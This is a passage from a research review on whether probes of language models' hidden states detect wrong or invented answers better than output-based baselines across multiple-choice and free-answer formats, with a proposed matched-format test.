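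The researchers also divided the identifiers into five groups and tested classifiers on each group after training them on the other four. The baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.0285, almost exactly Qwen's gain in multiple choice. This supports the ceiling explanation, but the new split also changed the labels and hidden states, because each test counted only the identifiers in its own group.

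A weak baseline, by contrast, inflates the apparent gain from hidden states. Removing the generation signals lowered the baseline AUROC for Qwen's multiple-choice answers to 0.568 and raised the apparent gain to 0.257, even though the complete detector's AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.825.

Combining signals can also weaken a baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicts models' sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. Adding hidden states to its combined baseline raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but entropy alone reached 0.727, so part of the gain only recovered what combining the signals had lost. The interval for the gain also included zero.

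Li and colleagues' results show that hidden states add information in both formats, but the information may differ between them. The two tasks had different content and different definitions of an error. The researchers trained a separate probe for each task and never tested either probe on the other task. One probe used the hidden state averaged over the identifier's tokens, while the other used the hidden state at the token of the chosen letter. The researchers also planned to compare the tasks statistically, but a programming mistake supplied the wrong predictions, so the comparison produced no valid result.

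### A model that always says yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that a model's hidden states identified valid conclusions much better than its answers did, and they traced most of this gap to a single number. They gave Qwen3-0.6B sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Of 1,200 conclusions, half were valid and half contained one edit that made them invalid, usually a reversal such as adding "not". The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

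Most of this information was available without a probe, from the margin between the model's scores for two possible next tokens:

m = score(YES) − score(NO).

When these are the only two answers allowed, the model answers yes if m is above zero. The margin was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but it tended to be larger for valid ones (AUROC 0.887). If the model had answered yes only when m exceeded about 2.93, its accuracy would have been 81%. Villuri and colleagues chose this threshold using other logical structures, so they did not fit it to the conclusions being tested. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by about the same amount, mainly by lowering the margins so that about half fell below zero.

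The probe's advantage over the margin shrank as model size increased, from 0.076 in this model to 0.010 in Qwen3-4B and 0.008 in Qwen3-8B. Larger models also failed in other ways. When Qwen3-8B could reply freely, 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "yes" nor "no". Its accuracy was 85%, compared with 94% when it had to choose between the two words.

A model may therefore accept a false statement because its threshold for saying yes is too low, even if it ranks true statements above false ones. An open question about a birthplace has no such threshold, so there is no reason to expect this error to carry over. A detector trained on these verdicts could also predict errors just by checking whether the conclusion is valid, since the model is wrong on every invalid conclusion and right on every valid one.

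Without the premises, the probe's AUROC was still 0.817, probably because some edited sentences sounded implausible by themselves, so the probe did not rely on logic alone. Edits that only swapped who did what were harder to detect from the sentence alone. On these edits, the probe's AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is good evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises. However, the prompt contained all the necessary information, so the experiment does not test the recall of facts.

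### Errors that show in the text

The same study also had models write the conclusions themselves. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness, now detected errors better than a probe of the hidden states did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the features reached an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818 under strict grading, and 0.970 and 0.837 under lenient grading. Combining the two did not improve detection.

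The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot. A false birthplace is harder to detect from surface features, because "Ghent" looks as complete as the right answer, so the result doesn't show that such features can detect most confabulations. Still, it shows that a successful probe on free text is weak evidence of hidden knowledge unless the researchers also test the text itself.

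Automatic labels can also inflate detectors' scores. When Villuri and colleagues graded answers by their overlap with keywords, the probe scored 0.856 and the surface features 0.870. But longer or more complete answers tend to contain more keywords, so both detectors could have scored well partly by predicting keyword overlap rather than correctness. When two language models graded the answers by meaning instead, the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

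### Two answers to the same question

A detector that compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question can't rely on the question's difficulty. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made this comparison with Ouro-RLTT, a model that passes each token through the same layers four times, on logic puzzles whose answers could be true, false or unknown. The probe used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and only from responses that had not stated an answer by that point.

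On a set of 1,164 puzzles, some held out for testing, the probe had an AUROC of 0.683, and a baseline using token probabilities and facts about the puzzle, such as proof length, had 0.681. Combining them raised the AUROC to 0.734, though the interval for the gain over the baseline just included zero. In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe gave the right answer the better score 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline, so the probe measured something besides question difficulty.

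Much of that signal was also visible in the text. A simple classifier that used the words in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the pairs correctly. Wrong answers usually came sooner, and the early reasoning may have contained signs of haste. In a larger set of pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer came sooner, but only 52% otherwise. On school mathematics problems, the probe was right in 53% of pairs, which Kirin treats as unresolved.

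Like Dingeto's test on free answers, this method needs at least one right answer to each question, so it cannot cover invented people or mistakes that the model makes every time.

### Does a model's own state have an advantage?

If probes only measured how hard a question is, another model's hidden states should predict a model's correctness just as well as its own. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model that had read the same question. On the full test sets, other models' hidden states did about as well as the model's own in most cases.

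The researchers then gave the best available reply to the difficulty explanation, which is that models tend to know the same facts. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. A probe on Gemma's hidden states might detect that Gemma knows an answer, which is a good clue that Llama knows it too. The success of such a probe therefore doesn't prove that Llama's hidden states lack information of their own.

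Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now predicted its correctness better than the other model's did in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they had no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers and grew from there, as one would expect if it came from the model trying to recall the fact.

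The advantage was small when the researchers added the larger Qwen3-32B to the comparison, at most 0.034 AUROC on average across layers, and it disappeared in one case. Testing on disagreements also favours a model's own hidden states. If Gemma answers correctly and the two models disagree, Llama must be wrong, so a probe that has learned to treat Gemma's correctness as evidence of Llama's will be misled.

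This penalty could only arise if Gemma's hidden states contained information about Gemma in particular. The experiment is good evidence that models have some internal signals about factual recall that are specific to each model, but developers can't use the size of the gap to estimate how much a detector would gain on ordinary questions. The probes also used only the question, before the model had written an answer, and the study did not compare answer formats.

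### Guesses, false beliefs and abstention

Forced choice creates a different problem, because its errors mix guesses with false beliefs. A model that chooses Ghent may have learned that Ghent is the answer, or it may be guessing. Its right answers also include lucky guesses. In free answers, a model can often abstain, which removes some guesses, as it did for Koriat and Goldsmith's students.

Another invented example shows how much this can matter. A model is asked 100 questions. It knows the answers to 40, firmly believes wrong answers to 20 and has no information about the other 40. A detector perfectly identifies the questions where the model has no information but cannot tell knowledge from false belief. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the model guesses 10 of those 40 correctly. When it answers in its own words, it either invents answers to all 40 or declines 36 and invents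 answers to 4.

| Format | Right answers | Wrong guesses or inventions | False beliefs | AUROC of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Free answers, no abstention | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.83 |
| Free answers, 36 declined | 40 | 4 | 20 | 0.58 |

The last AUROC covers only the questions the model answered. The model's knowledge and the detector's signal are the same in all three rows, but the AUROC changes depending on whether the model may decline to answer. A researcher who compared only the first and third rows might wrongly conclude that the signal had failed to transfer, because the mixture of errors differs between them.

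Counting refusals as errors would distort the result in another way. Kazei's probe distinguished refusals from wrong answers better than it predicted correctness, so a detector could score well by detecting upcoming refusals, where a user least needs a warning.

### A test with matched formats

The test of transfer outlined earlier uses the same facts in every format, reshuffled options, comparable tokens and a probe trained on each format. It also needs to account for difficulty, abstention and clues in the text. Researchers should include both famous and obscure composers, and report results separately for each level of difficulty.

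Reshuffling the options can also help show which wrong answers are guesses. If the model chooses Ghent wherever it appears in the list, it probably has a stable false belief, or at least a stable preference. A further version should include "I don't know" as an option, so that the model can abstain in both formats.

The labels should distinguish right answers, wrong answers and refusals. People should check the answer key and a sample of the labels, since a town may have two names or sources may disagree about a birthplace. The grader should check that the town is the right one for that composer, not just that it exists.

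If the model wrote out its chosen option instead of replying with a letter, researchers could apply the probes to comparable tokens in both formats, such as the last token of "Ghent". In the multiple-choice format, that token would still come after the list of options.

In each format, the baseline should include the question, the answer's wording, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. Another model's hidden states would provide a further check for signals of general difficulty. For transfer to free answers, the most useful quantity would be

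transferred gain = AUROC(free-answer baseline + multiple-choice probe) − AUROC(free-answer baseline).

Suppose, again with hypothetical numbers, that the free-answer baseline has an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the multiple-choice probe raises it to 0.80, while adding the free-answer probe instead raises it to 0.86. The gains are 0.02 and 0.08, so about a quarter of the hidden states' contribution to detecting invented answers would carry over from multiple choice. The multiple-choice probe might still score 0.75 alone on free answers, which would look like successful transfer even though most of its information was already in the baseline.
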